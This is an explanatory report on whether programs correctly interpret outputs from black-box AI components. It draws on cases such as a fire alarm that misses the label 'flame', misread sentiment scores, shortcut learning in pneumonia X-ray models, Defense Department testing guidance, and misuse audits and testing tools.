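# Black-box AI components: can other systems interpret their outputs correctly?

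## What does it mean for another system to interpret an AI output correctly?

Software increasingly contains artificial intelligence (AI) models as working parts. A program sends a photograph, a recording or a text to a trained model, gets back a label, a number or a sentence, and acts on it, often before any person has seen it. Many such models are black boxes: engineers can observe what goes in and what comes out, but the provider withholds the inner working, or nobody can make sense of it. The behaviour of the whole system then depends on whether the model's output is right and also on whether the program takes that output to mean what it does mean. Much of the research on testing neural networks concerns the network by itself and leaves out the program around it, as Wan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Testing of Software that Uses Machine Learning APIs*, point out. (An API,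 or application programming interface, is the set of calls through which one program uses another.)

One of the programs they examined is Phoenix, a 284-line fire alarm program on the code-sharing site GitHub. Phoenix sends a photo to Google's image-classification service, which returns a list of labels. The program joins the top three labels into one string and sounds an alarm if the string contains "fire". For one photo of a fire, the service returned "light", "world" and "fire", and the alarm went off. For another, it returned "amber", "orange" and "flame", and the alarm did not go off. The service had recognised the flames, but Phoenix did not check for the word "flame".

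An AI component is a trained model built into a larger system, together with its interface. Here, the component is Google's service and the call Phoenix uses to reach it. Phoenix is the receiving system, the program, machine or other model that takes a component's output as input and acts on it. A misreading occurs when a receiving system acts on a meaning or degree of reliability that the output does not have. A model error is an output that is wrong about the world, however well the receiving system reads it. By these definitions, Phoenix misread a correct output.

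Phoenix seems to be at fault rather than the service, even though the photo shows a fire and "fire" is among the labels the service can return. "Flame" is also true of the photo, and it is also in the service's vocabulary of nearly 20,000 labels. A classifier that picks a few labels from so many will not always pick the one a programmer had in mind. The fix also suggests that Phoenix was at fault, because it worked without any change to the model. In tests by Wan and colleagues, the original program sounded the alarm for about 41% of the photos that an image search had returned for "fire". When the program also checked for "flame" and "ash", it sounded the alarm for 85% of them, with no false alarms among the test photos.

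The same line of code can be affected by both a misreading of the output and the model's own errors. A waste-sorting program in the same collection compared the labels with "aluminum", a word that the service never returns. Changing it to "metal" helped, but the program still recognised fewer than half of the test images for that material, and the researchers attributed the remaining failures to the limits of the service. A crash in ordinary software shows that something needs fixing, but even a working classifier is wrong some of the time, so a developer who sees a missed alarm has to work out whether to fix the program or accept the model's errors.

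The output and the reading can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. Both cases in the upper row of the table use the Phoenix photos. The cases in the lower row are hypothetical, though the fault in Verlan, a program meant to find animals in photos, is real.

| | The program reads the output correctly | The program misreads the output |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is right** | The labels for a fire include "fire". Phoenix sounds the alarm. | The labels for a fire include "flame" but not "fire". Phoenix sounds no alarm. |
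| **The output is wrong** | The service labels a sunset "fire". Phoenix sounds the alarm, as it should on that label, and the alarm is false. | The service labels a cat "cushion". Verlan reports an animal anyway, because its test for animals comes out true for every object. The two faults cancel. |

Verlan's developer meant to check whether an object's name was "dog" or "animal". The condition instead checks whether the name is "dog" or whether the word "animal" by itself counts as true, which it always does, because Python treats any non-empty text as true. The program therefore classifies any photo with at least one recognised object as a photo of an animal. It would appear to work very well on a test set of only animal pictures.

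Cancelling faults make it hard to test a system by its final action alone. A success may come from a sound system or from two faults that offset each other, and a failure may come from the model or from the program. Fixing only one of two cancelling faults can even make the result worse. For example, once a programmer corrects Verlan's condition, the cat labelled "cushion" drops out of the results. To find out whether a program reads its component correctly, a tester has to compare the component's output both with the world and with what the program did next.

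### Format, meaning and reliance

A program can fail to interpret an AI output correctly at three levels. At the level of format, it may be unable to parse the output at all. FortniteKillfeed, a game assistant that Wan and colleagues also tested, uses Google's service to find text in an image, then reads the first item in the returned list without checking that there is one. When the image is blank, the service correctly returns an empty list, and the program crashes.

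At the level of meaning, a system has to identify correctly what a label or number stands for. Phoenix fails at this level, as do a photo program that waits for the label "face" when the service's label is "human face" and a program that looks for "pants" when the service uses "trousers". These programs parse every output without crashing, but the instruction that depends on the missing word doesn't run. A developer could catch the "pants" error by checking the provider's list of labels, but the same check would miss the error in Phoenix, because "fire" is on the list. Phoenix's developer needed to know that the service sometimes uses a related word for the same thing, which the list doesn't show.

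Numerical outputs raise the same difficulty. Google's service for judging the emotional tone of a text returns two figures, a "score" and a "magnitude", rather than a category such as "positive" or "negative", so each developer has to choose the cutoffs between emotions. Two programs can receive identical figures and apply different cutoffs, and at least one may then be treating neutral remarks as complaints.

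At the level of reliance, correct interpretation depends on how far the program can trust the output for a particular decision. Each label from the image service comes with a confidence score, which indicates how likely the label is to be correct. Phoenix discards this score, so a doubtful "fire" label in third place has the same effect as a near-certain one in first place.

No single cut-off would suit every program. Suppose a missed fire is 99 times as bad as a needless alarm, and let p be the probability of a fire. Raising the alarm is worthwhile whenever 99p is greater than 1 − p, which means whenever p exceeds 1%. A photo album that files pictures under "fire", and for which a wrong entry is about as bad as a missing one, should do so only when p exceeds 50%. At a probability of 10%, the alarm should act on the label and the album should ignore it, although both received the same output.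 Using the model's score as p is valid only if the model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 turn out to be true.

Failures at each level are detected differently. A format failure often causes a crash or an error message. A failure of meaning causes neither, but a person can spot it in a single case by comparing the photo, the labels and the program's action. Misplaced reliance usually cannot be established from one case, because a label with a score of 0.8 may be wrong without the score being misleading. A tester needs to count how often the label was right across many cases.

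### The older vocabulary of interoperability

Engineers who connect separately built systems have drawn similar distinctions for decades. They call the ability of these systems to connect, exchange data and use it as intended "interoperability". In *Systems Interoperability Types*, Maciel, Valle and colleagues (2023) examined 37 literature reviews and collected 36 types of interoperability with 117 definitions. They judged only eight types to have a stable meaning. Syntactic, semantic and pragmatic interoperability are among the eight, but the agreement on "pragmatic" is based on little evidence, because only three of the 37 reviews covered it, compared with 30 for "semantic".

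*Implementation of Formal Standard for Interoperability in M&S/Systems of Systems Integration* (Mittal, Zeigler and Risco-Martin, 2024) defines syntactic, semantic and pragmatic interoperability in terms of a sender and a receiver. Two systems interoperate syntactically if the receiver can parse the message, semantically if the receiver assigns it the same meaning as the sender did, and pragmatically if the receiver reacts as the sender intends. In the paper's military examples, an order to a multinational force has to keep its meaning through translation, and a position has to reach ground forces as grid coordinates but ships and aircraft as latitude and longitude. Pragmatic interoperability also requires the troops to carry out the order as the commander meant it, which presupposes that it arrived in time and with its meaning intact.

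The distinction grew partly out of disappointment with the High Level Architecture, a standard the US Defense Department fostered for linking simulations. Programs that followed it could exchange data, but according to Mittal and colleagues, experience with the standard forced its proponents to admit that exchanging data was not the same as interacting coherently.

Format corresponds closely to the syntactic level, and meaning to the semantic level. Reliance corresponds less closely to the pragmatic level, because pragmatic interoperability, as defined above, depends on what the sender intends, and an image classifier has no intentions. Google's engineers intended the service to label pictures for any customer, but they had no view on when a particular customer's fire alarm should go off. The standard for reliance therefore has to come from the output's actual reliability and the consequences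 of the decision at hand. A receiving system relies on an output correctly if it gives the output the weight that its track record in such cases supports. This standard is narrower than the pragmatic level, which also covers the wider context and effect of a message, but a tester can measure it.

The semantic level needs a similar adjustment, because an agreement on what a term means doesn't determine how a trained model uses it. Older models of interoperability call for a common reference model that both sides use, since two human organisations can agree on a term's meaning. The provider of a trained model can publish a list of labels, but what "flame" means in practice depends on which pictures the model gives that label to, and a receiving system that relies on the dictionary definition may misinterpret it.

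The gap between format and meaning remains in newer components. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) surveys 18 protocols for exchanging messages between language-model agents, which are language models that use tools and work with other agents. It describes increasingly mature support for transport and message structure, but few ways within the protocols for one agent to ask another for clarification or to verify what it has understood. Developers handle meaning in prompts and in the code around each model, much as the developer of Phoenix handled it in one line.

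### The question in the Defense Department's guidance

In April 2024, the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) asked the department's testers to consider the other systems that receive an AI's outputs, with the question "Can they interpret AI outputs correctly?" The question appears under interoperability in the office's framework for testing how AI integrates into larger systems. That framework also covers functionality, reliability, compatibility and security (CDAO, 2024). It is one of four CDAO frameworks for planning AI tests, and the others cover models, the people who work with them, and operational use.

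The framework is non-binding guidance and contains no procedure for answering the question. Phoenix is an example of why a plain yes or no would be of little use. It parses the labels without difficulty, so it would pass a test of data exchange between the two programs, but it gets the meaning wrong for a large share of fires. Reliance can hardly be tested because Phoenix discards the confidence scores. A tester would have to ask the question separately for each level and would need an independent way to know the correct reading.

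CDAO described the frameworks as a first step and promised more detailed guidebooks. In July 2026, its *Testing and Evaluation* page still offered the integration framework as a reference, alongside a self-assessment checklist that covers whether teams test the whole system as well as its components.

The Department of Defense issued binding rules in December 2024 with *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing, where testers judge a system under realistic conditions of use. Testers must evaluate how the AI model interacts with the system's other components, and the consequences of potential errors. That requirement is broad enough to cover misreadings, though it does not single them out. The manual also lists interpretability among the things to evaluate, but the term there refers to how well humans can interpret the model's decisions. The manual excludes generative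 AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for it mature.

Two months later, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) provided guidance for the earlier, developmental stage of testing. It distinguishes trained models from older AI programs whose rules people wrote by hand. Testers can treat hand-written programs as "just software", and applying a component's specification to the whole system raises no special problem. For many trained models, the department considers comprehensive traditional testing no longer feasible. Its reasons include unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the opacity of some models, and it warns that these make it hard to generalise from particular tests. A program that has interpreted a hundred outputs correctly may therefore still misinterpret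 the next.

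## Why does the opacity of a model make correct interpretation hard to establish?

The opacity that the Defense Department warns about can mean three things. A supplier may withhold the model. Engineers may have the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but be unable to make sense of them. Or nobody may have written down what a correct output would be. This last problem matters most for interpretation, because a tester who has a written definition of correct output can check a program without seeing inside it. Without that definition, the tester cannot establish whether the program is correct, even with access to every weight.

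### What each kind of opacity takes from a tester

When a supplier withholds a model, testers can't examine how it was developed. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues ask an assessment team to inspect the training data, compare it with data from where the system will run, review the source code and retrain the model independently. A team that receives only the finished system has to find substitutes for these steps or skip them. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a roadmap for military testers from the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) report that proprietary restrictions have already made several systems black boxes for testers. They want testers to have rights to the decision software, and a buyer can negotiate for those rights.

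A model's weights can be unreadable even to someone with full access to them. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained their own network on chest X-rays, but they could not tell from its 6,963,081 parameters which features of an image had produced a given score. The tools for finding out, such as heatmaps that highlight influential parts of a picture, were inexact. A tester who cannot interpret the weights cannot work out in advance how the model will treat an input that nobody has tried.

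The missing specification is a different sort of gap, because no specification exists. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) points out that engineers turn to machine learning precisely when they cannot state the rule they want a program to follow. No rule determines whether a photo caption is correct, and two human judges may disagree about it. Even where each answer is clearly right or wrong, people expect a trained model to get some wrong, so one wrong answer does not count as a bug.

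Kästner and colleagues contrast this with tax software, in which one part computes income, another the deductions and another the text of the return. The tax rules specify what each part should produce from what it receives, so a tester could check the program without seeing its code, by entering figures and comparing the results with the rules. Captioning has no such specification, and seeing inside a captioning model would not give the tester one.

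### A fault that a document could locate

A written specification can settle how a program's output should be interpreted, as the loss of a spacecraft shows. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), a ground program calculated the push from small thruster firings and wrote the figures to a file, which the navigation software used to estimate the spacecraft's path. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor. The last planned course correction aimed for a closest approach to Mars of 226 km. A later reconstruction put the closest approach at 57 km, below the minimum survivable altitude of about 80 km. Contact ended on 23 September 1999.

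The navigation software misread the file, but it followed the specification. The fault lay with the program that wrote the file, whereas in the fire alarm program Phoenix it lay with the reader. Without the specification, investigators could have found that the two spacecraft programs used different units, but not which one was wrong.

Having the specification was not enough to reveal the fault. For the first four months of the flight, formatting errors kept the navigators from using the file. They began using it in April 1999, after engineers fixed the format, and within about a week they could see that something was wrong with the figures. They did not trace the cause, partly because most of the thrust acted at right angles to the line of sight from Earth, where their measurements could not detect it directly. The units error was discovered on 29 September, six days after the spacecraft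 was lost. NASA's board found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end. Once people compared the file with the specification, they could identify the faulty program, the quantity and the conversion factor.

### What a learned label stands for

The meaning of a trained model's label comes from the examples in the training data and the habits of whoever labelled them, and it can differ from what the label's name suggests. The label has no standard definition like that of a unit such as the newton-second.

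The X-rays that Zech and colleagues used came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The label "pneumonia" meant something slightly different at each. At Mount Sinai, software labelled a case positive if the radiologist's written report explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The researchers considered this more liberal than the labelling at the other two. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images carried the label, compared with about 1% at each of the others, though sicker patients at Mount Sinai probably account for part of the gap.

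The researchers trained their network on Mount Sinai and NIH images together. On new images from the same two sources, it had an AUC of 0.931, meaning a 93.1% chance of scoring a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing would give 0.5. On the Indiana images, the AUC fell to 0.815. The researchers then ranked the Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone, which gave an AUC of 0.861. The network also did much worse within either hospital, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, than on the two combined. A good part of its apparent skill at finding pneumonia came from recognising the source of an image.

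Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means that a model relies on something that correlates with the right answer in its training data but may not do so elsewhere. To test whether the difference between hospitals was the cause, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital. In every set, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

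| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the shares were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as in the usual test. The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored in the usual test and the worse it tended to score in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the gap between the two tests is large in every set with unequal shares.

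Suppose a hospital program uses such scores to decide which X-rays a radiologist sees first. It takes a high score to mean "probably pneumonia", but the score also partly means "probably from Mount Sinai". The program therefore misinterprets the output, even though it parses the number correctly and uses the label in its ordinary sense. Its programmer could not have discovered this from the label or the test result of 0.931.

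### Whose fault is a failure?

To tell whether a failure is a model error or a misreading, someone has to know whether the output was right. Kästner and colleagues illustrate the problem when nobody knows with an image-captioning system that Besmira Nushi and others analysed in 2017. A detector names the objects in a photo and gives each a confidence score. A language model then writes 500 candidate sentences about those objects, and a ranker compares the sentences with the photo and picks one.

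For one photo, the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. The detector had reported one with low confidence. The language model generated an odd sentence that included it and ranked that sentence 108th of the 500, but the ranker chose it anyway. This could be called a model error by the detector, or a misreading by the ranker, which gave a low-confidence object too much weight. A rule for handling low-confidence objects would determine which component was at fault, but the system had no clear division of responsibilities among its parts.

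Repairing one part of a captioning system did not reliably improve its captions. The system's caption for a photo of a teddy bear mentioned a computer that wasn't there. When researchers replaced the object detector's output with a perfect list of objects, the new caption described a person holding the bear, though the photo showed no person. A repair can also make ordinary software look worse, but only by exposing an existing bug that a programmer can find and fix. Here the new error came from the language model, which rated people with glasses as more plausible than bears with glasses, and not from a second bug of that kind.

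Kästner and colleagues conclude that learned components compose badly. Accuracy figures are a poor substitute for specifications because the accuracy of each part doesn't determine the accuracy of the whole system. Suppose a detector is right for 90% of photos, and the program that reads its outputs acts correctly on 90% of the correct ones. Let q be the share of wrong outputs on which the program still acts correctly. The whole system is then right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × q of cases, or between 81% and 91%. A tester can't calculate q from the two accuracy figures and has to run the parts together to find it. The program's 90% may also not hold if it was measured on cleaner outputs than this detector produces.

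Correct interpretation is harder to establish when more programs read the same output. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes the problem of "undeclared consumers", programs that use a model's output without the knowledge of the team responsible for the model. Such a program may read predictions from a log file that someone left accessible. The team cannot test whether the program interprets the predictions correctly, because they do not know that it exists, and they may break it by improving the model.

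Another problem is entanglement. A trained model mixes its inputs, so changing one can alter how much all the others count. Suppose one model produces a score that is always too high, and a second model is trained with that score as an input. Training adjusts the second model to the inflated score. If the first model's team then corrects the score, the second model keeps compensating for an error that no longer exists. It misinterprets the corrected score because training gave the inflated score a meaning that nobody wrote down.

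Sculley and colleagues also object to passing predictions around as plain numbers. They argue that in a robust system, a prediction would carry information about the model that produced it and how to use it. Their paper explains how these problems arise but does not establish how common they are.

### The case that opacity changes little

Programmers have long built on closed software written by others. AgileConnection's *Testing AI Systems*, an article for software testers, concludes that a team whose product only consumes AI outputs can keep its usual testing approach. The team should treat the AI tool as a black box, like any other third-party product, and check that its own software behaves correctly when it receives an output. The Phoenix case partly supports this, since Wan and colleagues found and repaired Phoenix's fault without inspecting the internals of Google's model.

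Kästner and colleagues also accept that the problem is not fundamentally new. Most real specifications are informal and incomplete, if they exist at all. Telephone engineers in the 1990s found that call forwarding and call waiting each worked alone but conflicted when the line was busy, because both applied to the same call. Engineers learned to cope by testing parts together, keeping them from interfering with one another, and setting safe defaults. For example, when several components of a self-driving car suggest different speeds, the car can use the lowest without anyone needing to know why they differ.

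One can also argue that a receiving system does not need an explanation of the outputs it uses. A fire alarm can work without an explanation of why an image service returned "flame", as long as the service reliably returns "flame" or "fire" when something is burning.

Much of this is right, but the advice to check that a product "behaves correctly" on an output assumes that the tester knows what the output means. That usually holds for format, but often not for meaning. A tester who feeds Phoenix the label "fire" will see it pass, and will discover the problem only by thinking of "flame" or by running real photos through the service. Kästner and colleagues identify what is different about learned components. When two teams disagree about an ordinary component, they can in principle still write the missing specification and use it to decide who should change what. For a trained model they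 have only its accuracy on a set of examples, and that doesn't settle what a particular output should have been. (Documentation can narrow the gap by describing the training data and the intended use.)

### Can testers infer anything about untested cases?

Requiring reliable behaviour also leaves open which situations the requirement covers. Porter and colleagues claim that testers cannot draw conclusions about how a black-box system will behave in scenarios they have not tested. They compare a model with an aircraft. Engineers understand aerodynamics well enough to test a plane near the limits of its operating range and infer that it is safe in between, but they usually have no such theory for a trained model. For example, a self-driving car trained where kerbs or banks raise the ground at the road's edge may learn to detect the rise. It would then appear to detect road edges perfectly in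 those places but miss the edge of a road beside a cliff, where the ground drops.

Even when a model is opaque, random testing can give evidence that its outputs are rarely misread. If the true rate of misreading were 1%, a tester who drew 300 cases at random from those the system will meet would find no misreadings only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). This reasoning requires no knowledge of what happens inside the model, but it applies to future cases only if they come from the same mix as the tested ones. The pneumonia network's test result on images from Mount Sinai and NIH fairly described how it would perform on more images from that mix, but it was misleading for images from Indiana, which was outside the mix.

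Elsewhere in their roadmap, Porter and colleagues say more carefully that the less testers understand a system, the less far they can extrapolate from tested to untested cases, and the more data they need. This version fits the evidence better. It leaves the black-box approach sound for a program that stays within the conditions of its tests, provided someone would notice if it left them. The Mount Sinai results suggest that noticing is hard. Two departments of that hospital used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart every time, but the researchers noticed the differences only when they looked through the images by hand.

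Porter and colleagues also conclude that testers, who usually look for bad behaviour, should instead look for behaviour they did not predict, even when it is good. People can plan around a known weakness, but an unexpected success means the testers were wrong about how the system decides, so their other predictions deserve less trust too.

### What looking inside adds

One family of methods tries to link activity inside a network to concepts that people can name. Porter and colleagues describe the basic idea, which their road example can illustrate. Testers collect images of roads and label each one for features such as a kerb, a painted line or a rise in the ground. They run the images through the network and record how strongly each node in an inner layer responds. Then they look for a statistical link between a label and a response, most simply by subtracting a node's average response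 to images without rising ground from its average response to images with it. A large difference suggests that the node carries information about rising ground. The testers can then predict that the car will miss the edge of a road beside a drop, and check the prediction in a simulation.

Such a link is only a correlation. If kerbs and rising ground nearly always occur together in the images, the same node will appear to respond to both, so the testers need images that have one without the other. Later layers may also not use the information that a node carries. The method covers only features that someone thought to label, which would have been a problem with the scanners at Mount Sinai. It also needs many realistic images, which developers would also like to use for training. Testers cannot use it if the supplier withholds the inner layers.

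Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. They then divided each image into 49 regions and calculated how strongly each region alone indicated a hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of about 36 regions identified the source with at least 95% certainty. Highlighted images showed that the network had detected a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but removing the token would not have solved the problem, because many other regions also identified the hospital.

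These results showed that the images contained information about which hospital they came from, but because they came from a network trained to identify hospitals, they could not show that the pneumonia network used that information. The researchers found evidence that it did by varying how well the hospital predicted pneumonia across the five training sets and observing how the results changed. This experiment required the training data and the ability to retrain the model, but it did not require inspecting the weights. For a tester negotiating with a supplier, access to the data may therefore be more useful than access to the weights.

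Inspecting a model's internals can show that an output does not mean what its name suggests, for example if a "road edge" detector responds to rising ground, but it cannot establish what the output should mean. Even a network that relied only on the lungs would have learned Mount Sinai's "pneumonia" label from cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Whether that label is close enough to the disease depends on how the receiving program uses the output.

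Porter and colleagues also recommend equipping systems to record data about themselves during tests, exercises and real missions. To check interpretation, the record would need to include the component's output, the receiving system's action and, where possible, the network's inner responses at the same moment. The record helps only if someone uses it. The Mars Climate Orbiter routinely calculated its own velocity changes, with software that used the correct units, and sent them to Earth, but the navigation team did not learn that these data existed until long after launch. NASA's board concluded that comparing them with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error.

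## How often does application code misread AI outputs, and how are the faults found?

Phoenix and Verlan are only two programs, so they can't show how common such faults are. The same research group published the first large count a year before its tests of those two. *Are Machine Learning Cloud APIs Used Correctly?* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) audited 360 open-source programs that call models run by Google or Amazon and found at least one misuse in about 69% of them.

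Most of these misuses did not involve reading an output. The audit counted anything that made a program less accurate, slower or more expensive than necessary. For example, 206 programs sent files to a service without checking that it would accept them, and 106 sent images at a resolution that slowed the call without improving the answer. The figure for misread outputs comes from one service, Google's sentiment analysis, which estimates the emotional tone of a text. Of the 62 programs that used it, 24 (39%) misread its output.

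The researchers had no list of known faults, because the services were new and the projects' bug trackers had few reports of such problems. They looked through about 1,200 randomly selected programs on GitHub and kept the 360 that did some real work with the model's input or output. Two researchers then read every call to a model. When they suspected a misuse, they wrote test cases and compared the program with an alternative way of using the service.

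Some of the faults that the audit lists under "calling the wrong API" are also misreadings. Whats-In-Your-Fridge photographs the inside of a fridge and suggests recipes from the food it finds. It calls Google's image classification, which describes the picture as a whole, when it needs object detection, which names each object. It then treats the description as a list of the fridge's contents, so it misses most of the food. Five of the 57 programs that used either service chose the wrong one. Phoenix was among them, so it probably also misses small flames in a large picture, whatever words it checks for.

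### The sentiment example

Google's sentiment service returns a score from −1 to 1, which gives the direction of the emotion, and a magnitude from 0 upwards with no limit, which gives its strength. According to Google's documentation, developers should use the two together. If either is close to zero, the text counts as neutral. Otherwise, the sign of the score determines whether it is positive or negative. Wan and colleagues give 0.15 as an example cut-off for "close to zero".

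JournalBot, a journal program in the audit, uses only the score. If a user's average score is below zero, its message begins by saying the user may be having a hard time. If the average is between 0 and 0.5, the message congratulates the user on having "some decent times". The table applies both rules to hypothetical entries, with 0.15 as the cut-off for both numbers.

| Journal entry | Score | Magnitude | Google's rule | JournalBot |
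|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day of laundry and errands | −0.1 | 0.1 | Neutral | Hard time |
| Another day of laundry and errands | 0.1 | 0.1 | Neutral | Decent times |
| A lovely wedding and a bitter quarrel | −0.05 | 4.0 | Neutral | Hard time |
| A bereavement | −0.8 | 0.8 | Negative | Hard time |

JournalBot handles the bereavement entry correctly, so a developer who tested it on a few strongly worded entries would not notice the fault. Its developers confirmed the fault when the researchers reported it.

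However, ignoring the magnitude is only a rough sign of misreading. A program that treated every score between −0.15 and 0.15 as neutral would agree with Google's rule on all four entries without using the magnitude. A program can also make mistakes that using the magnitude would not fix. *Automatic and Efficient Customization of Neural Networks for ML Applications* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a food-delivery program that classes a restaurant review as negative if its score is below 0.3. It would class a review with a score of 0 as negative, and checking the magnitude too would not change the cut-off.

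### Why the counts range from 39% to 1.5%

Wan and colleagues also built a checker that analyses code without running it, so that they could look beyond the programs they had read by hand. It finds each call to the sentiment service, follows the result through the program's functions, and reports a fault unless it finds code that uses both numbers. The checker flagged 360 of 975 Python programs that call the service, or 37%. (The manual audit also covered 360 programs, by coincidence.) The researchers checked 30 of the flagged programs and found one false alarm, a program that passed both numbers to a web page the checker could not analyse.

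A later catalogue suggests that professional developers know the problem too. Ben Amor, Abdellatif and Ghaleb (2025) defined 20 kinds of misuse in *A Comprehensive Multi-Vocal Empirical Study of ML Cloud Service Misuses*, drawing on research papers, providers' documentation and the code of 87 GitHub projects. They found 290 instances of misuse in the projects. One of the 20 kinds is "Misinterpreting output", for which they give JournalBot as the example.

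They also surveyed 50 practitioners, about 12% of those invited. Of these, 80% agreed that misinterpreting output is a misuse. Among those who agreed, 20% said they encountered or introduced it in more than three-quarters of their projects, and 62% said in some projects. "Some projects" could mean anything from one project to nearly three-quarters of them, so the survey can't be used to calculate how often the misuse occurs. The answers also depend on respondents recognising a fault that usually causes no crash.

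The lowest rate comes from a newer automatic checker, described in *MLmisFinder* (Ben Amor, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026). It found misread output in 1.5% of 817 GitHub repositories that use machine-learning services from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

| Count | Programs in the count | Share with misread output |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, by hand | 62 that call Google's sentiment service | 39% |
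| The same 24 faults, over the whole audit | 360 that call any Google or Amazon model | 6.7% |
| Wan and colleagues, by checker | 975 that call Google's sentiment service | 37% |
| Ben Amor and colleagues, by checker | 817 that use any of three providers' services | 1.5% |

Much of the gap arises because the two rates use different denominators. Only programs that call the sentiment service can misread its score, and they made up 17% of the 2021 audit. Across all 360 programs, the 24 faults come to 6.7%, which is between four and five times the newer figure instead of 26 times. The samples also differ, since Wan and colleagues deliberately took a third of their programs from language services, while the 817 repositories include projects that use a cloud service to train their own models.

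MLmisFinder also applies a narrow rule. It looks for code that uses one of the values needed to interpret an output but ignores another, such as the score without the magnitude. That rule would not catch the missing "flame" in Phoenix, or a comparison with a label that the service never returns. Even within its rule, the checker found only 76.2% of the misread outputs in 107 projects that three people had examined by hand, though it raised no false alarms. Correcting for the missed cases would raise 1.5% only to about 2%, so they explain little of the gap.

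The figures for MLmisFinder are also hard to reconcile. A recall of 76.2% requires at least 21 real cases in the 107 hand-checked projects, of which the tool found 16. But those projects were sampled from 817 repositories, and 1.5% of 817 is only about 12. Both figures can be right if some repositories contain several cases, but the paper doesn't give the breakdown. If each of the 21 cases were in a different project, the rate in the hand-checked sample would be about 20%.

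The older checker's figure is uncertain too. In the original spot check, 29 of 30 reports were right, but when Ben Amor and colleagues reran the checker on 68 of their projects, it had a precision of 17.3% and a recall of 56.2%. Those percentages would fit a checker that made 52 reports, 9 of them correct, and so found 9 of 16 real cases.

Ben Amor and colleagues blame rigid rules written for particular Google services. The difference between the samples may matter as much, because every program in the original test called the sentiment service, while the 68 projects used a wide range of services. There is no good reason to assume that the rerun's error rates apply to the original 975 programs. If they did, about 11% of those programs would misread the service, instead of more than a third. However, the spot check of 30 programs is weak evidence for the higher figure.

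The safest claim is that in 2020, 39% of a sample of open-source programs that called Google's sentiment service did not interpret its two numbers as Google advised. Among open-source programs that use any cloud model, a reasonable estimate is that a few per cent contain this fault. That estimate doesn't cover all misreadings, because the counts leave out most errors with labels. None of the audits covers closed commercial code, and Wan and colleagues could not tell how widely people used the programs they studied. The counts also don't measure how often a faulty program acts wrongly, which for JournalBot would depend on what its users write about.

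### How Keeper finds faults by running the program

Keeper, the tool that exposed the faults in Phoenix and Verlan, runs the program on realistic inputs, whereas a checker that only reads code is limited to the patterns its developers thought of. Wan and colleagues built Keeper on symbolic execution, an established technique that treats a program's inputs as unknowns, works out the conditions for reaching each branch of the code, and solves for inputs that meet them.

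This technique doesn't work directly on a program that calls an image model. The tester would have to carry more than 50,000 unknown pixel values through a network with hundreds of millions of parameters, and the provider doesn't disclose the network. Keeper therefore skips the model and treats its output as the unknown.

For example, the waste-sorting program from the first section goes through a photo's labels one by one. It sorts the item as organic if it finds "food", as recyclable if it finds "paper" or "aluminum", and as non-recyclable if it finds none of these words. Keeper solves for the labels that lead to each result. It treats "paper" and "aluminum" as separate cases, even though they lead to the same result, because they describe different objects and the program may handle one well and the other badly.

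Keeper then finds photos that should produce those labels. To do this, it uses what the researchers call a "pseudo-inverse" of the model, which turns a label back into pictures. For image labels, the pseudo-inverse is Bing's image search. Keeper searches for "paper", for example, and uses the top results as test photos. The researchers avoided Google's own search engine to reduce the chance that it would share errors with the Google service being tested.

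Keeper needs different pseudo-inverses for other kinds of model. It prints a word on an image to test a program that looks for that word in pictures, and uses a speech synthesiser to test one that responds to speech. No search engine can find a text with a given sentiment score, so the researchers instead use a public collection of 1.6 million tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral.

Keeper then runs the program on the inputs and checks whether each photo takes the intended branch. If fewer than 75% of the photos meant for a branch reach it, Keeper reports an accuracy failure. For the recyclable branch, only 13% did. Keeper reports dead code if no photo reaches the branch, and it also records crashes. For sentiment, it reports a failure when a single branch receives large shares of both positive and negative tweets.

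The last step is to decide whether the program or the model is at fault. Keeper collects the labels that the service returned for the failed photos and discards those with no close link to the original word in Wikidata, a public database of concepts. It then adds the remaining labels to the program's condition one at a time, starting with the one that helps most, as long as the gain in correct matches outweighs any new false ones. One program checked for "building", "estate" or "mansion" and matched 33% of the relevant photos. Adding "house", "architecture" and "window" raised that to more than 75%. If adding labels is enough, the fault lies in how the program reads them. Otherwise, Keeper suggests trying a more accurate service or processing the input first.

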